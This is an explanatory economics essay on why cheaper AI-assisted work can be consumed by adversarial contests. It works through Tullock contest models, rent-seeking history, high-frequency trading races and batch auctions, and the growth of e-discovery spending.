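# When AI Productivity Gains Are Consumed by Adversarial Arms Races

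## How can better tools leave everyone no better off?

In economics, a contest is a situation in which parties spend resources to win a larger share of a prize whose total size does not grow with their spending. A lawsuit over an inheritance is a contest because the lawyers affect only who gets the estate, not how large it is. A campaign for elected office and two firms' lobbying for a single licence are also contests.

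Production works differently. A farmer with a better plough gets more food from a day's labour, and if the neighbours buy the same plough, there is more food still. But if both lawyers in the inheritance case get a better research tool, each finds more precedents and writes a stronger brief, while the court still has one estate to divide. If the lawyers bill as many hours as before, the heirs together are no richer. Each lawyer still had good reason to use the tool, since one who went without it would probably have lost ground.

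Artificial intelligence makes searching, drafting and arguing much cheaper, and people do a good deal of all three in order to beat somebody. Adair Turner (2025), a former chairman of Britain's Financial Services Authority, has made this point about law firms. Language models let lawyers go through every possible precedent, but if the opposing firm can do the same, neither side gains a lasting advantage. Marketing departments are in the same position when their competitors can target customers just as well. (Turner expects large benefits from AI elsewhere, in drug discovery for instance.)

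### A hundred farmers

Turner had set out the underlying logic seven years earlier, in his lecture *Capitalism in the age of robots* (2018). In his example, 100 farmers grow one unit of food each. Their productivity doubles, so 50 farmers can now grow all 100 units and the other 50 need other work. In the ordinary story of economic growth, they go to work in factories and make another 100 units' worth of cars and washing machines. In Turner's variant, 25 of them become criminals and 25 join a police force that defends the farmers against the criminals.

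There is still one unit of food per person, and nobody has a washing machine. People don't want either of the two new "services", crime and policing, for its own sake. With 25 criminals around, the farmers are right to pay for police, but the criminals and police together add nothing.

Measured productivity still rises, by 25 per cent according to the slides for the lecture *Capitalism in an Age of Robots* (2018). That figure depends on how a police officer's work is valued. Policing has no market price, so national statisticians generally value it at cost, and they generally leave crime out (a convention that also matters for growth forecasts). On the slide, the police earn the same as farmers. But each farmer now grows 2 units, and if each officer also counted as 2 units, total output would be 150 and the rise would be 50 per cent. The slide's 25 per cent follows only if each officer counts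 as 1 unit.

| What the 50 freed workers do | Food | Other measured output | Total | Change from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory work | 100 | 100 | 200 | +100% |
| Domestic service, at half a farmer's pay | 100 | 50 | 150 | +50% |
| 25 criminals, 25 police at 1 unit each | 100 | 25 | 125 | +25% |
| 25 criminals, 25 police at 2 units each | 100 | 50 | 150 | +50% |

Turner does not explain the choice of 1 unit, but it can be justified if everyone ends up eating equally. The 50 farmers grow 100 units, pay 25 in tax to feed the police, lose 25 to the thieves and keep 50, which is 1 unit each. An officer on 1 unit then earns what a farmer keeps, though only half of what a farmer grows. (Turner's slide on domestic servants uses what a farmer grows as the basis, since servants on half a farmer's pay count as 1 unit each and a farmer must therefore count as 2.) The argument holds whatever the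 officers count for, because the statistic still rises and food per person does not.

Turner calls activities of this kind zero-sum, meaning that one party's gain is another's loss, and argues that automation may affect them differently from other work. When machines take over farming or warehouse work, the number of jobs there falls, because people want only so much food and so many parcels. There may be no such limit on legal research. Each side wants to be better prepared than its opponent, so lawyers who use AI to search for precedents may research every case more intensively and keep their jobs and their fees.

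### Private gains, social gains and the vocabulary of contests

Economists call the problem with the farmers' police and criminals a gap between private and social return. The private return to an activity is the gain to whoever does it or pays for it. The social return is the net gain to everyone, including those who lose. A thief who takes a $500 bicycle has a private return of $500, but the social return is zero at best.

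Output can likewise rise without improving the outcome. Output is the work produced, such as briefs filed, and the outcome is what the client wanted, such as the end of a dispute. A firm that files twice as many motions has doubled its output, even if the client's case ends on the same day with the same result. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) build on this distinction in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*. They expect that advanced AI will not, by default, get consumers the legal outcomes they want at lower cost. One of the three obstacles they name is that legal work is adversarial; the others are regulation and the need for human oversight.

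Effort means the amount of work put into a contest, counted in hours, pages or messages. Spending is a poor measure of effort, because if a tool halves the price of a page and each side writes twice as many, spending doesn't change. Suppose each side in a lawsuit used to write 100 pages at $100 a page, and AI cuts the price to $50. If both sides still write 100 pages, each saves $5,000. If both write 150, each spends $7,500, and half of the possible saving goes into extra pages. At 200 pages, all of it does. The absorbed share is the fraction of the possible saving that goes into extra work, which is 0, 0.5 and 1 in these three cases.

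In the mathematical study of contests, rent dissipation is the loss of a prize's value to the money spent on winning it. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) measures it as total expected effort divided by the value of the prize, with both in the same units, so two rivals who each spend $40 on a $100 prize dissipate 80 per cent of it. Decisiveness, written *r* in the field's formulas, is how strongly a lead in effort raises the chance of winning. It is low where luck or the merits settle most cases and high where the side with slightly more effort nearly always wins.

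Reducing the effort needed to take part also leads to entry, the arrival of new contestants or new disputes. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (2026), a mathematical paper on how to divide prizes among many competitors, mentions a dramatic surge in proposals for research funding, which observers have linked to the wide use of AI. The funding agency's budget doesn't necessarily grow when more people apply, but the work of reading and judging proposals does. That work falls on reviewers, who might spend two hours on a proposal that an applicant produced in ten minutes.

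Effort spent on a contest can also benefit society, and such a benefit is called a by-product. For example, two well-prepared lawyers may lead a judge to a more accurate verdict, which people who had nothing to do with the case can then rely on.

Costly signaling looks like a contest but works somewhat differently. A costly signal is an act that tells others something about a person because only some people find it worth doing. Turner's example is a place at a top university, which students want partly because it shows employers that they had the ability to get in. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) separates such cases from the standard contest model, in which efforts set the odds and the winner is then drawn by chance. With a signal, the effort distinguishes strong candidates from weak ones. This difference matters when signaling becomes easier. An employer can learn something about an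 applicant's interest from a carefully tailored cover letter as long as it takes an evening to write. Once everyone can produce one in a minute, employers get more letters but learn less from them.

### Where the idea came from

Economists in the 1950s disapproved of monopoly, but when they measured the damage it did, they found very little. *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (Tullock, 2003) cites two studies of the United States, one that put the loss from monopoly at 0.07 per cent of national product and another that put it at 0.01 per cent. The estimates were this low partly because of how economists measured the loss. When a monopolist raises prices, most of what customers lose goes to the monopolist, and economists counted that part as a transfer, which costs society nothing.

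Gordon Tullock's *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967, reprinted in 2008) challenged that step. Tullock later gave the example of a firm that can earn a monopoly profit of $100 if it first spends $99 on driving out its rivals. The firm will spend the money and make a net profit of $1. The other $99 is no longer a transfer, because the firm has used it up. Theft uses up resources on both sides, since prospective thieves invest in stealing and prospective victims invest in preventing it. Tollison (2012), in *The economic theory of rent seeking*, stated the general idea that transfers turn into social costs when people spend real resources to capture them.

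The *American Economic Review* rejected Tullock's article as wrong, and the referee advised him to take out the part about theft. The *Journal of Political Economy* rejected it because the ideas were already well known. After a third rejection, again as wrong, it appeared in a new and rather obscure journal. The name "rent-seeking" came only in 1974, when Anne Krueger published essentially the same theory, with import licences in India and Turkey as the main case.

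Tullock's $99 is an illustration, not an estimate. It assumes a single firm that knows for certain what the monopoly will cost and bring in. It is little help in estimating how much of a prize's value real rivals spend competing for it (formulas for that came later), but it does show that we can't assume the amount is zero.

Jack Hirshleifer extended the argument from lobbying and burglary to knowledge. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) describes a community of identical people who each own claims to next year's corn, worth 200 units if the year is good and 80 if it is bad. They can trade these claims today, but they cannot plant or store anything. Suppose one person secretly learns that the year will be good. That person sells their bad-year claims, which will be worthless, uses the proceeds to buy claims to about 133 more good-year units, and ends up with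 about 333 units instead of 200. The extra corn comes entirely from other people. If everyone had learned the news at the same moment, prices would have adjusted immediately and each person would still have had 200 units. The community as a whole should therefore pay nothing for the forecast, even though each member has good reason to pay a lot to get it first.

The result depends on the ban on planting. Once people can change what they produce, a public forecast has value because everyone can prepare for the right kind of year. Hirshleifer accepts this and still finds that the private reward for knowing first can far exceed the benefit to everyone. In his horse-racing example, a race costs $100 to stage, and finding out which horse is fastest is worth $5 to society because it helps breeders. An owner who expects to win $90 in bets would not stage the race alone. But several owners, each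 convinced of having the fastest horse, will share the cost, and society spends $100 to learn something worth $5.

William Baumol's *Entrepreneurship* (1990) argues that how much talent goes into such things depends on the rules of the game, meaning what a society pays and honours. Enterprising people are always around, and the rules determine whether they invent things or fight over them. Wealthy Romans could respectably live on land, moneylending and the profits of political office, but not on industry or commerce, and Baumol connects this with Rome's failure to put much of its technology to use. In the United States, a firm that wins an antitrust suit can collect three times its damages. In Japan, Baumol notes, such a suit needed the permission of the Fair Trade Commission, which rarely gave it. American entrepreneurs therefore have more reason to choose their "closest advisers from the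 lawyers rather than the engineers".

Baumol acknowledges that historical illustrations like these do not prove the hypothesis, and Rome differed from later societies in many ways. The claim about incentives is still useful for thinking about a cheaper tool, because people will use such a tool wherever the private return is highest.

### Four questions to ask of an activity

It is safer to ask whether a particular activity is wasteful than to judge a whole profession. Turner gives a long list of wasteful occupations, including tax accountants, traders, lobbyists, compliance officers and think-tank staff, but warns that readers will agree with different halves of it depending on their politics. Turner also admits to having spent a significant part of a career in zero-sum work.

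Better tools can leave everyone no better off when people use them to compete for a fixed prize. Turner's Project Syndicate column *The Zero-Sum Economy* describes a gifted fundraiser who increases one charity's share of donations. If donors have set aside a fixed sum, the extra money comes from another charity with an equally devoted fundraiser. If good appeals persuade people to give more in total, at least part of the work is productive.

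In a contested divorce, each side's effort largely cancels the other's. In Turner's view, better lawyers on both sides leave the couple where they were, with larger bills. The effect is different when only one side gains. A tenant who can suddenly answer a landlord's lawyer is catching up in a lopsided contest, and the result may well be fairer even though the sum in dispute is the same.

Competitive effort is less wasteful when it leaves a useful by-product, but how much less depends on the by-product's value relative to the cost. In Hirshleifer's horse race, the by-product covers a twentieth of the cost. University study may recover a much larger share, since students who compete for a signal can also learn something.

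An applicant who must pay a fee that covers the review will consider whether the application is worth sending. When the reader pays for the review instead, the applicant lacks that reason to hold back, so tools that make applications easier to write can do harm even if applicants spend less than before.

Most activities are mixed. Turner stresses that any one of them can be partly creative and partly distributive, which makes the zero-sum share of an economy inherently difficult to measure. Fashion designers add variety to life but also compete for the same customers' money. Manufacturers make goods but also employ people to minimise their taxes. Baumol makes a similar point about takeovers and antitrust suits, some of which discipline bad managers or break up real monopolies. One person often does both kinds of work in a day. A lawyer drafting a will has no opponent, so a tool that halves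 the time can halve the bill. Later that day, the same lawyer may use the tool in a contested divorce, where the other side has it too and any advantage may cancel out.

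## How much of a cost saving does a contest absorb?

When a tool makes legal work cheaper, the two sides in a contested divorce can keep the saving or spend it on more hours of work. The standard mathematical model of a contest, named after Gordon Tullock, predicts that they will spend all of it. The prediction depends on assumptions that often fail in real contests, sometimes to the parties' benefit and sometimes not.

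### The Tullock contest

Suppose *n* parties compete for a prize worth *V* dollars. Each party decides how many hours of effort, *x*, to put in, and pays *c* dollars for each hour whether it wins or loses. All of them choose at the same time and care only about their average gain. Party 1's chance of winning is

p₁ = x₁ʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ)

where *r* is decisiveness. With *r* = 1, this works like a raffle in which every hour buys one ticket, so a party with 60 hours against a single rival's 40 has a 60 per cent chance. With *r* = 2, the same lead gives a 69 per cent chance, and with *r* = 0 the hours make no difference. (Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, uses a variant of this formula for attackers and defenders in computer security.)

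Party 1's expected net gain is Vp₁ − cx₁. It should keep adding hours until one more hour would raise its expected winnings by exactly *c*. If K stands for the sum of the other parties' terms in the formula, calculus gives the stopping point:

V · r · x₁ʳ⁻¹ · K / (x₁ʳ + K)² = c

Parties with the same prize and the same costs will all choose the same *x*. K is then (n − 1)xʳ, the bracket is nxʳ, and most of the powers of *x* cancel:

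r(n − 1)V / (n²x) = c

Multiplying both sides by *x* gives each party's spending in dollars:

cx = r(n − 1)V / n²

The price of an hour does not appear on the right-hand side of the equation, so it does not affect how much each party spends. If the price falls by 90 per cent, each party buys ten times as many hours and spends the same amount as before. The absorbed share is therefore 1, meaning that the contest absorbs the entire saving.

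The same result follows without calculus. A party's chance of winning depends only on the ratio of its hours to the others' hours. If everyone pays the same price per hour, a party that spends 60 per cent of the money gets 60 per cent of the hours, whatever the price is. The tool therefore doesn't change how the parties' spending determines their chances of winning, so they have no reason to change what they spend. This argument holds for any rule under which only the ratio of efforts counts, not just Tullock's formula.

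The spending formula does need one condition. Each party wins V/n on average, and if it has to spend more than that, it would do better to stay away. Setting r(n − 1)V/n² at or below V/n gives

r ≤ n / (n − 1)

The limit is 2 for two parties, 1.5 for three and about 1.11 for ten. Above it, the parties cannot settle on a steady level of effort. They all lose money if they all spend the same amount, but if they all stay away, any one of them could win everything with a single hour. They therefore have to vary their spending unpredictably, sometimes spending a lot and sometimes little or nothing. The price of an hour still makes no difference to their spending, because the same argument about shares of money applies.

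### A dispute worth $100,000

In a two-sided lawsuit over $100,000 with *r* = 1, the formula gives spending of $25,000 a side, or 125 hours at $200 an hour. Each side has an even chance of winning, and together they spend half the amount in dispute. Neither side buys a 126th hour, because it would cost $200 and raise that side's chance of winning from 50 to about 50.2 per cent, which is worth $199.

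Now a tool cuts the price of an hour to $20. If both sides kept to 125 hours, each would spend $2,500 and save $22,500. But the 126th hour is still worth $199 and now costs only $20. Against a rival who stays at 125 hours, the best choice is about 666 hours, which cost $13,300 and win 84 per cent of the time, for an expected gain of $70,900 after costs. Staying at 125 would yield $47,500. The rival has the same incentive to add hours, so both sides increase them until they reach 1,250, where another hour is worth only $20. Each has then spent $25,000 for an even chance of winning, just as before the tool.

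Somebody also has to read all this. Suppose the court needs one hour, costing $500, for every 50 hours that the parties put in. The parties' total rises from 250 hours to 2,500, so the court's time rises from 5 hours to 50 and its bill from $2,500 to $25,000. The parties are exactly where they were, and the public pays $22,500 more. (A court that also became ten times as efficient would keep its bill at $2,500, which means it would need the full benefit of the technology just to stand still.)

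The next table shows how the totals change under other assumptions. "Total cost" is what both sides and the court spend.

| Case | Hours per side | Spending per side | Court's bill | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pay $200 an hour | 125 | $25,000 | $2,500 | $52,500 |
| Both pay $20 | 1,250 | $25,000 | $25,000 | $75,000 |
| One pays $20, the other $200 | 413 and 41 | $8,264 | $4,545 | $21,074 |
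| Both pay $20, *r* = 1.5 | 1,875 | $37,500 | $37,500 | $112,500 |
| Both pay $20, loser repays half of winner's costs | 2,500 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Both pay $20, limit of 500 hours | 500 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Both pay $20, limit of 125 hours | 125 | $2,500 | $2,500 | $7,500 |

### When only one side has the tool

If the two sides pay different prices, c₁ and c₂, and *r* = 1, each spends Vc₁c₂/(c₁ + c₂)². The side that pays c₁ wins with probability c₂/(c₁ + c₂), which here is 200/220, or 10/11. Both sides spend far less than before, because the side without the tool has too small a chance of winning to justify spending more, and the side with the tool is likely to win without doing so.

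The side with the tool can now expect a net gain of about $82,600, up from $25,000, while the other side's expected gain falls to about $800. The other side therefore has reason to pay up to $24,000 for the same tool. Once it has the tool, both sides can again expect $25,000, minus whatever they paid the vendor.

Early results from a new tool are therefore a poor guide to its lasting benefits. The first law firm to adopt one could truthfully report that it wins more cases for less money, and even the total cost of its cases could fall. These gains disappear when opposing firms catch up. This isn't a reason to keep them from catching up, because a 10/11 chance of winning that comes from having better software isn't just.

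### What raises the bill

Spending rises in proportion to *r*, so a tool that increased the advantage of preparing more than the other side would raise spending at any hourly price. At *r* = 1.5, the parties and the court together spend more than the sum in dispute. A tool could also lower *r* if it let both sides search so thoroughly that the judge saw every relevant precedent, because putting in more hours than the other side might then hardly matter.

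Spending also depends on the strength of the case. Suppose the facts favour one side so much that each of its hours counts for three of the opponent's. With *r* = 1, that side wins three times in four, and each side spends $18,750. This is less than in an even case, but it still doesn't depend on the price of an hour.

Rules about who pays can have a larger effect. So far each side has paid its own lawyers, but in England the loser generally repays part of the winner's costs. If the loser repays half, an extra dollar of legal work effectively costs a side only 50 cents. Spending that dollar raises the refund the side can expect to receive and lowers the refund it can expect to owe, and with *r* = 1 the two effects together are worth exactly 50 cents. Each side then doubles its spending to $50,000, so together they spend the equivalent of the whole prize, even before court fees.

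Spending can even go up because work has become cheaper. Suppose the judge does some independent research, which is worth as much to each side as 50 hours of its own work. Each side then buys 50 fewer hours than it would without that research. At $200 an hour, it buys 75 hours for $15,000. At $20 an hour, it buys 1,200 hours for $24,000, so a 90 per cent fall in price raises spending by 60 per cent. Each side could have saved $13,500 by keeping to its original 75 hours, and the absorbed share of that saving is about 1.7. The ratio argument fails here because the judge's contribution stays the same size while the parties' hours multiply. That contribution is a large part of the case at $200 an hour and discourages the parties from adding much. Above $500, neither side would hire anyone, but at $20 they can buy enough hours to far outweigh the judge's work.

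Cheaper work can also use up a prize by drawing in more entrants. For example, a $100,000 research grant might be open to anyone who first spends a fixed sum *F* on learning the rules and registering. With *r* = 1, each of *n* applicants can expect to gain V/n² before paying *F*. People keep entering until that gain falls to *F*, which happens when *n* is the square root of V/F. If *F* is $1,000, ten people apply, and each spends another $9,000 on the proposal. If *F* falls to $40, fifty apply, and each spends another $1,960. Total spending is $100,000 in both cases, so the applicants as a group gain nothing from the grant. With the lower *F*, reviewers also have five times as many proposals to read. The fixed cost is what keeps people out, and a lower hourly price alone would not bring in anyone new, because each applicant would still spend as much as before.

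A lawsuit usually has a set number of parties, but cheaper preparation can bring new lawsuits. In the example, each side's expected net gain is a quarter of the sum in dispute. If starting a case costs $5,000, a claimant who expects to fight to the end will sue only over sums above $20,000. If it costs $500, the threshold falls to $2,000. Some of the new small claims will be good ones that people previously had to drop.

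### What lets the parties keep the saving

The simplest way to preserve the saving is to limit effort. With a limit of 125 hours, each side keeps the full $22,500 saving. With a limit of 500 hours, each keeps $15,000, so the contest absorbs one third. A limit of 1,300 hours has no effect, because neither side wants to work that many. Both sides gain from a binding limit, although each would like to be exempt from it.

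Courts can count pages more easily than the hours spent writing them. A page limit protects the judge's time well but the parties' time less well, since a side can spend any number of hours improving the same 30 pages, and AI makes it easy to test a hundred drafts.

Some contests have a natural limit. If a dispute depends on a small file that either side can fully work through in 300 hours, both stop there, spend $6,000 and keep 84 per cent of the possible saving. A real contest has such a limit only if the two sides eventually run out of things to find or say.

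The extra hours can be worth having if they produce useful by-products, such as more accurate verdicts. In the example, the parties spend the same as before, so the 2,250 additional hours cost them nothing more, but they cost the court $22,500, or $10 an hour. If better-argued cases produce more accurate verdicts, and outsiders gain more than $10 from each extra hour on average, society is better off than it was before the tool. But the parties could instead have stayed at 250 hours and kept $45,000 between them. Compared with that, each extra hour costs $30, of which the parties pay $20 and the court $10. A by-product worth $15 an hour would therefore leave society better off than before the tool, but worse off than if the parties had used the tool and stayed at 250 hours. The gain per hour is also only an average, since a judge probably learns much less from the 1,250th hour of work on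 a case than from the 50th.

### The race for microseconds

Testing the theory requires a contest in which everyone's tools have improved enormously and someone has measured the prize. Stock trading comes close to meeting these conditions.

On a modern exchange, trading firms post prices at which they will buy or sell a share, and they earn the spread, the gap between the two prices. When news changes what the share is worth, the posted prices are briefly out of date, and a quick rival can trade at the old price before the firm that posted it cancels. Traders call this sniping, or latency arbitrage. The exchange's computer handles messages one at a time in order of arrival, so one firm always comes first, even if all the firms see the news at the same moment and have identical equipment.

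*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) studied a futures contract and a fund that both follow the S&P 500 index of American shares. Their prices normally move together, but when one moves, the other may lag by a few thousandths of a second, and traders who are fast enough can profit from the gap. According to a summary by the Richmond Fed, the median gap shrank from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011 as traders got faster, yet the profitability of the gaps stayed constant. The paper valued this one trade at roughly $75 million a year.

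We would expect this if the firms' efforts cancel out. It is also an extreme case of Hirshleifer's point about foreknowledge, since the winner learns only what the losers will know a fraction of a second later. Firms have nevertheless bought microwave links between financial centres, fibre-optic cables across oceans, and space next to exchanges or on their roofs. They now measure the race in microseconds (millionths of a second) and even nanoseconds (billionths).

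*Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measures much more of the market than one trade between two products. Ordinary market records show only successful trades and cancellations, so a race looks like any other trade. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill used the legal powers of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority to obtain every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange about 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015. These roughly 2.2 billion messages included the replies telling traders they were too late. The paper counts a race when at least two participants acted on the same share at the same price at almost the same moment, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

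The study found about 537 races a day for each of the hundred largest companies, or roughly one a minute. These races made up about 22 per cent of trading volume in those shares. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4 per cent of races, the winner's message arrived slightly after the first loser's, but small random delays inside the exchange reversed the order. In the model's terms, *r* is very high, though luck still plays a small part.

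The average race was worth only about £2, and a fifth of races showed a loss one second later. But there were so many races that their profits added up to 0.0042 per cent of all trading, or 42 pence on every £10,000. Firms that post prices recover what they lose in races by charging investors a wider spread. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that eliminating these races would reduce investors' cost of trading, as measured by the spread, by 17 per cent.

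The profits at stake are roughly $5 billion a year when scaled up from London to all the world's stock markets. Estimates range from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending mainly on how close together two messages must be to count as a race. The figure is rough because it applies London's rate to markets with different structures and leaves out bonds, currencies and futures. Aquilina and colleagues say that ordinary households need not worry about the effect on their retirement savings.

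The $5 billion prize would equal the waste only if firms spent all of it on the race, and none of these studies measured what firms spent. The six most active firms won 82 per cent of the races, and a contest with so few winners may leave them a substantial profit. The evidence therefore confirms that much better tools did not shrink the prize or end the race, but not that the absorbed share was 1.

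Trading costs fell substantially as computers replaced people on trading floors, mostly between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) cites evidence that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made posted prices more informative. The firms that snipe also supply many of the prices that others trade on. Investors benefited from having computers post prices, but it is much harder to see what they gain when one computer beats another by 5 microseconds.

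### Batch auctions

Budish and colleagues blame the exchange's rules for the race and propose to change them. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then hold an auction, instead of handling orders one at a time. It would rank all the offers to buy and sell, find the price at which the two sides match, and carry out every trade at that price. If there were too few shares to go round at that price, the exchange would divide them in proportion to order size.

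Suppose a firm has offered shares at £10.00 when news makes them worth £10.02. Under the present rules, the fastest sniper buys them at £10.00 and makes 2 pence a share. In a batch auction, several snipers could submit orders before the interval ended. A sniper who bid £10.00 would lose to one who bid £10.01, so competition would push the price to about £10.02 and the firm would lose almost nothing. The firm would also have time to cancel its offer. Being 10 microseconds faster would help only if the news arrived in the last 10 microseconds of the interval, which is one ten-thousandth of it. Unlike a cap, a batch auction leaves traders free to spend what they like on speed, but it removes most of the reason to do so.

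Aldridge's main objection to batch auctions is delay. No one can trade between auctions, so there are no new prices to learn from. Theoretical work that Aldridge cites finds that when news comes at unpredictable times, auctions should be far more frequent than the news. In Aldridge's own model, batch auctions rank below ordinary exchanges, partly because even the most impatient trader has to wait half an interval on average. If auctions were a tenth of a second apart, that wait would be a twentieth of a second. Such a short wait seems unlikely to harm someone investing for retirement, though it might matter to firms that trade in several markets at once.

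The best real-world comparison is Taiwan, which moved in the opposite direction when its stock exchange replaced auctions every 5 seconds with continuous trading on 23 March 2020 (Taiwan Stock Exchange, *Continuous trading was launched in the Taiwan capital market*, 2024). Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reports that trading volume rose and spreads narrowed. The paper uses Hong Kong's exchange as a comparison because the change came during the upheaval of the pandemic. Citadel Securities is a market maker, so it has an obvious interest in the result.

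A study by Lee, Riccò and Wang, which Aldridge summarises, also found improvements in liquidity (how easily investors can trade without moving the price) and in how well prices reflected information. The improvements were significant for small and medium-sized companies, but large companies' prices became only marginally more efficient. Faster traders took more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller stocks lost more. Other researchers have reported that the switch made trading more expensive, as the theory of sniping predicts. Even if the favourable findings are right, they concern 5-second auctions, an interval fifty times longer than a tenth of a second. An earlier change in Taiwan, from 25-second to 5-second auctions, also improved overall market quality. Both results fit the view that 5 seconds was too long.

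Europe already has short batch auctions, which run alongside continuous trading. When the European Union's markets regulator, ESMA, reviewed them in 2019, it found that 99.9 per cent of the orders took their price from elsewhere and about 80 per cent of trades happened at the midpoint of the continuous market's spread. These auctions can protect a trader from snipers, but they rely on the continuous market to discover the price, so they don't show how a market with only batch auctions would work.

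Ordinary continuous trading declined between 2022 and 2025, while batch auctions, closing auctions and direct trading with dealers grew, according to an April 2026 ESMA document cited in Aldridge's *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026). This is consistent with investors wanting to avoid the arms race, though they could have other reasons, such as hiding a large order. *Optimal Rebate Design* (2025) cites a study of data from Euronext, a group of European exchanges, which concluded that auctions often work better than a continuous order book.

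Exchanges have been reluctant to adopt this remedy. They sell fast connections and data feeds to the firms in the race, and *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) cites work by Budish and others that attributes the reluctance to the income an exchange would lose by making speed worthless. The winning firms also profit from speed, so they too have reason to keep the present rules. One American exchange, IEX, took a milder step and delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds.

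Batching can also fail, as blockchains show. They process transactions in groups, much like a batch auction, but whoever assembles a group can choose the order of the transactions inside it. Traders therefore compete for a favourable position and for control of the order, rather than on speed. To prevent this, the operator of a batch auction has to treat all the transactions in a batch as simultaneous.

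Batch auctions help when all traders understand the news at once and differ only in speed, but even a perfect one would not end the race to interpret news better. If one firm's AI can interpret a central bank's statement better than its rivals' can, that firm will still profit, and a tenth of a second between auctions gives its computers more time to work. *Financial Epiplexity* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) models such a race for computing power, in which a trading advantage fades as the rest of the market learns to extract the same patterns. Better analysis can also make prices reflect more information, which helps people decide where to invest.

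## Did digital search make lawsuits cheaper?

Economists could study the race between trading firms because the exchange kept every message. Lawsuits leave much poorer records, but legal work is closer to the work that AI is now making cheaper. American lawyers went through an earlier version of this change when software began to sort documents for them. The software cut the hours needed to review a document collection, but total spending on review kept rising. Rivalry between the parties is only one of several possible reasons.

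### Two ways to raise the other side's bill

Before an American civil case goes to trial, each side can demand documents from the other. Lawyers call this exchange discovery, or e-discovery when it involves emails and other electronic files. The side that receives a request collects the files, reads them, and hands over the relevant ones, though it may withhold privileged documents, such as confidential advice from its lawyers.

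Each side in a lawsuit mostly pays its own costs, and *Legal Tech, Civil Procedure, and the Future of Adversarialism* (Engstrom and Gelbach, 2020) describes two problems that result. The first is that parties ask for too much. A request for five years of email from 40 managers takes a few minutes to write but could take the other side's lawyers months to answer. Having to read whatever comes back is the main restraint on the requesting side.

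The second problem is that the side holding the documents decides which ones are relevant to its opponent's case. It has good reason to hand over as little useful material as possible, and it can hide a damaging email among thousands of harmless ones. Curl and colleagues recount an extreme case in which one side printed its documents on dark red, foul-smelling paper.

In the contest model, each side paid for its own hours. In discovery, one side can make the other spend money, so even a useless request can help the side that makes it if the opponent settles to avoid the cost of answering. Cheaper review could make this problem better or worse. A party that can search a million documents cheaply has less reason to keep its request narrow. But a huge request is less of a threat to a company that can answer it cheaply, and good search software makes it harder to hide an email among many other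 documents.

### What RAND found in 57 cases

The most detailed cost figures come from RAND's *Where the Money Goes* (2012), by Nicholas Pace and Laura Zakaras. Eight very large companies provided data on 57 cases, some of which were regulatory investigations. The companies were not a random sample, and they chose which cases to include, so the results don't apply to companies or lawsuits in general.

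Review typically made up 73 per cent of the cost of producing documents. Processing, which includes removing duplicates and converting files, made up 19 per cent, and collection 8 per cent. Pace and Zakaras saw little room to make human review cheaper. Temporary lawyers' pay probably could not fall any further, and even the most optimistic claim about speed, 100 documents an hour, left only 36 seconds for each. Human reviewers were also inconsistent. In one experiment, seven teams of lawyers sorted the same 28,000 documents in 12,000 groups. One team judged 23 per cent of the groups relevant, and another 54 per cent.

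The alternative was predictive coding, which works much like a spam filter. Lawyers read a sample of the documents and mark each one as relevant or not. The software uses these examples to score how likely each remaining document is to be relevant. The lawyers then check a new sample and correct the mistakes, and the software revises its scores. They repeat this until they rarely disagree with the software. Then the lawyers generally read only the documents that score above a chosen threshold.

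Suppose a collection of 100,000 documents contains 10,000 relevant ones. The software flags 12,000, of which 8,000 are relevant. It has found 80 per cent of the relevant documents (its recall), and 67 per cent of what it flagged is relevant (its precision). The lawyers read 12,000 documents plus the training samples, instead of all 100,000. Lowering the threshold for flagging a document would find more of the missing 2,000 but give the lawyers more to read.

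RAND cites one 2009 study, which estimated that predictive coding would have saved about 80 per cent of the lawyers' hours on a set of documents they had already reviewed by hand. The estimate excluded the software vendor's fees. If the software had been free and review costs had fallen in line with hours, the total cost of producing documents would have dropped by about 58 per cent.

None of the eight companies used predictive coding for review. No judge had clearly approved it, and few lawyers wanted to be the first to defend it in court if something went wrong. Some doubted that it could spot privileged documents or the one crucial email. Outside law firms, which received about 70 per cent of the money spent on producing documents, also stood to lose income. So the potential saving wasn't lost to an arms race, because the companies weren't yet using the technology.

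Judges soon began to accept the method. Engstrom and Gelbach cite a federal court in New York that in 2015 called it acceptable in appropriate cases. They also cite an expert in a tax dispute who testified that it would cut discovery costs from $500,000 to $80,000. By 2018, 54 per cent of companies in a survey of corporate lawyers had used it.

### Total spending since 2012

ComplexDiscovery's *Market Intelligence* series estimates worldwide spending on e-discovery software and services:

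| Year | Spending |
|---|---|
| 2012 | $4.73 billion |
| 2019 | $11.23 billion |
| 2020 | $10.89 billion |
| 2021 | $13.10 billion |
| 2024 | $16.89 billion |
| 2025 | $19.61 billion |
| 2030 (projected) | $28.08 billion |

Spending roughly quadrupled between 2012 and 2025, as predictive coding spread. Review's share fell from RAND's 73 per cent to an estimated 62 per cent, but spending on review alone in 2025 was still far more than the whole industry took in 2012.

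These figures come from a private model that combines other firms' market research, companies' disclosures and analysts' judgement into a middle estimate. They aren't adjusted for inflation, and they include investigations as well as lawsuits. They also measure the industry's total sales, which can rise without any single case becoming more expensive.

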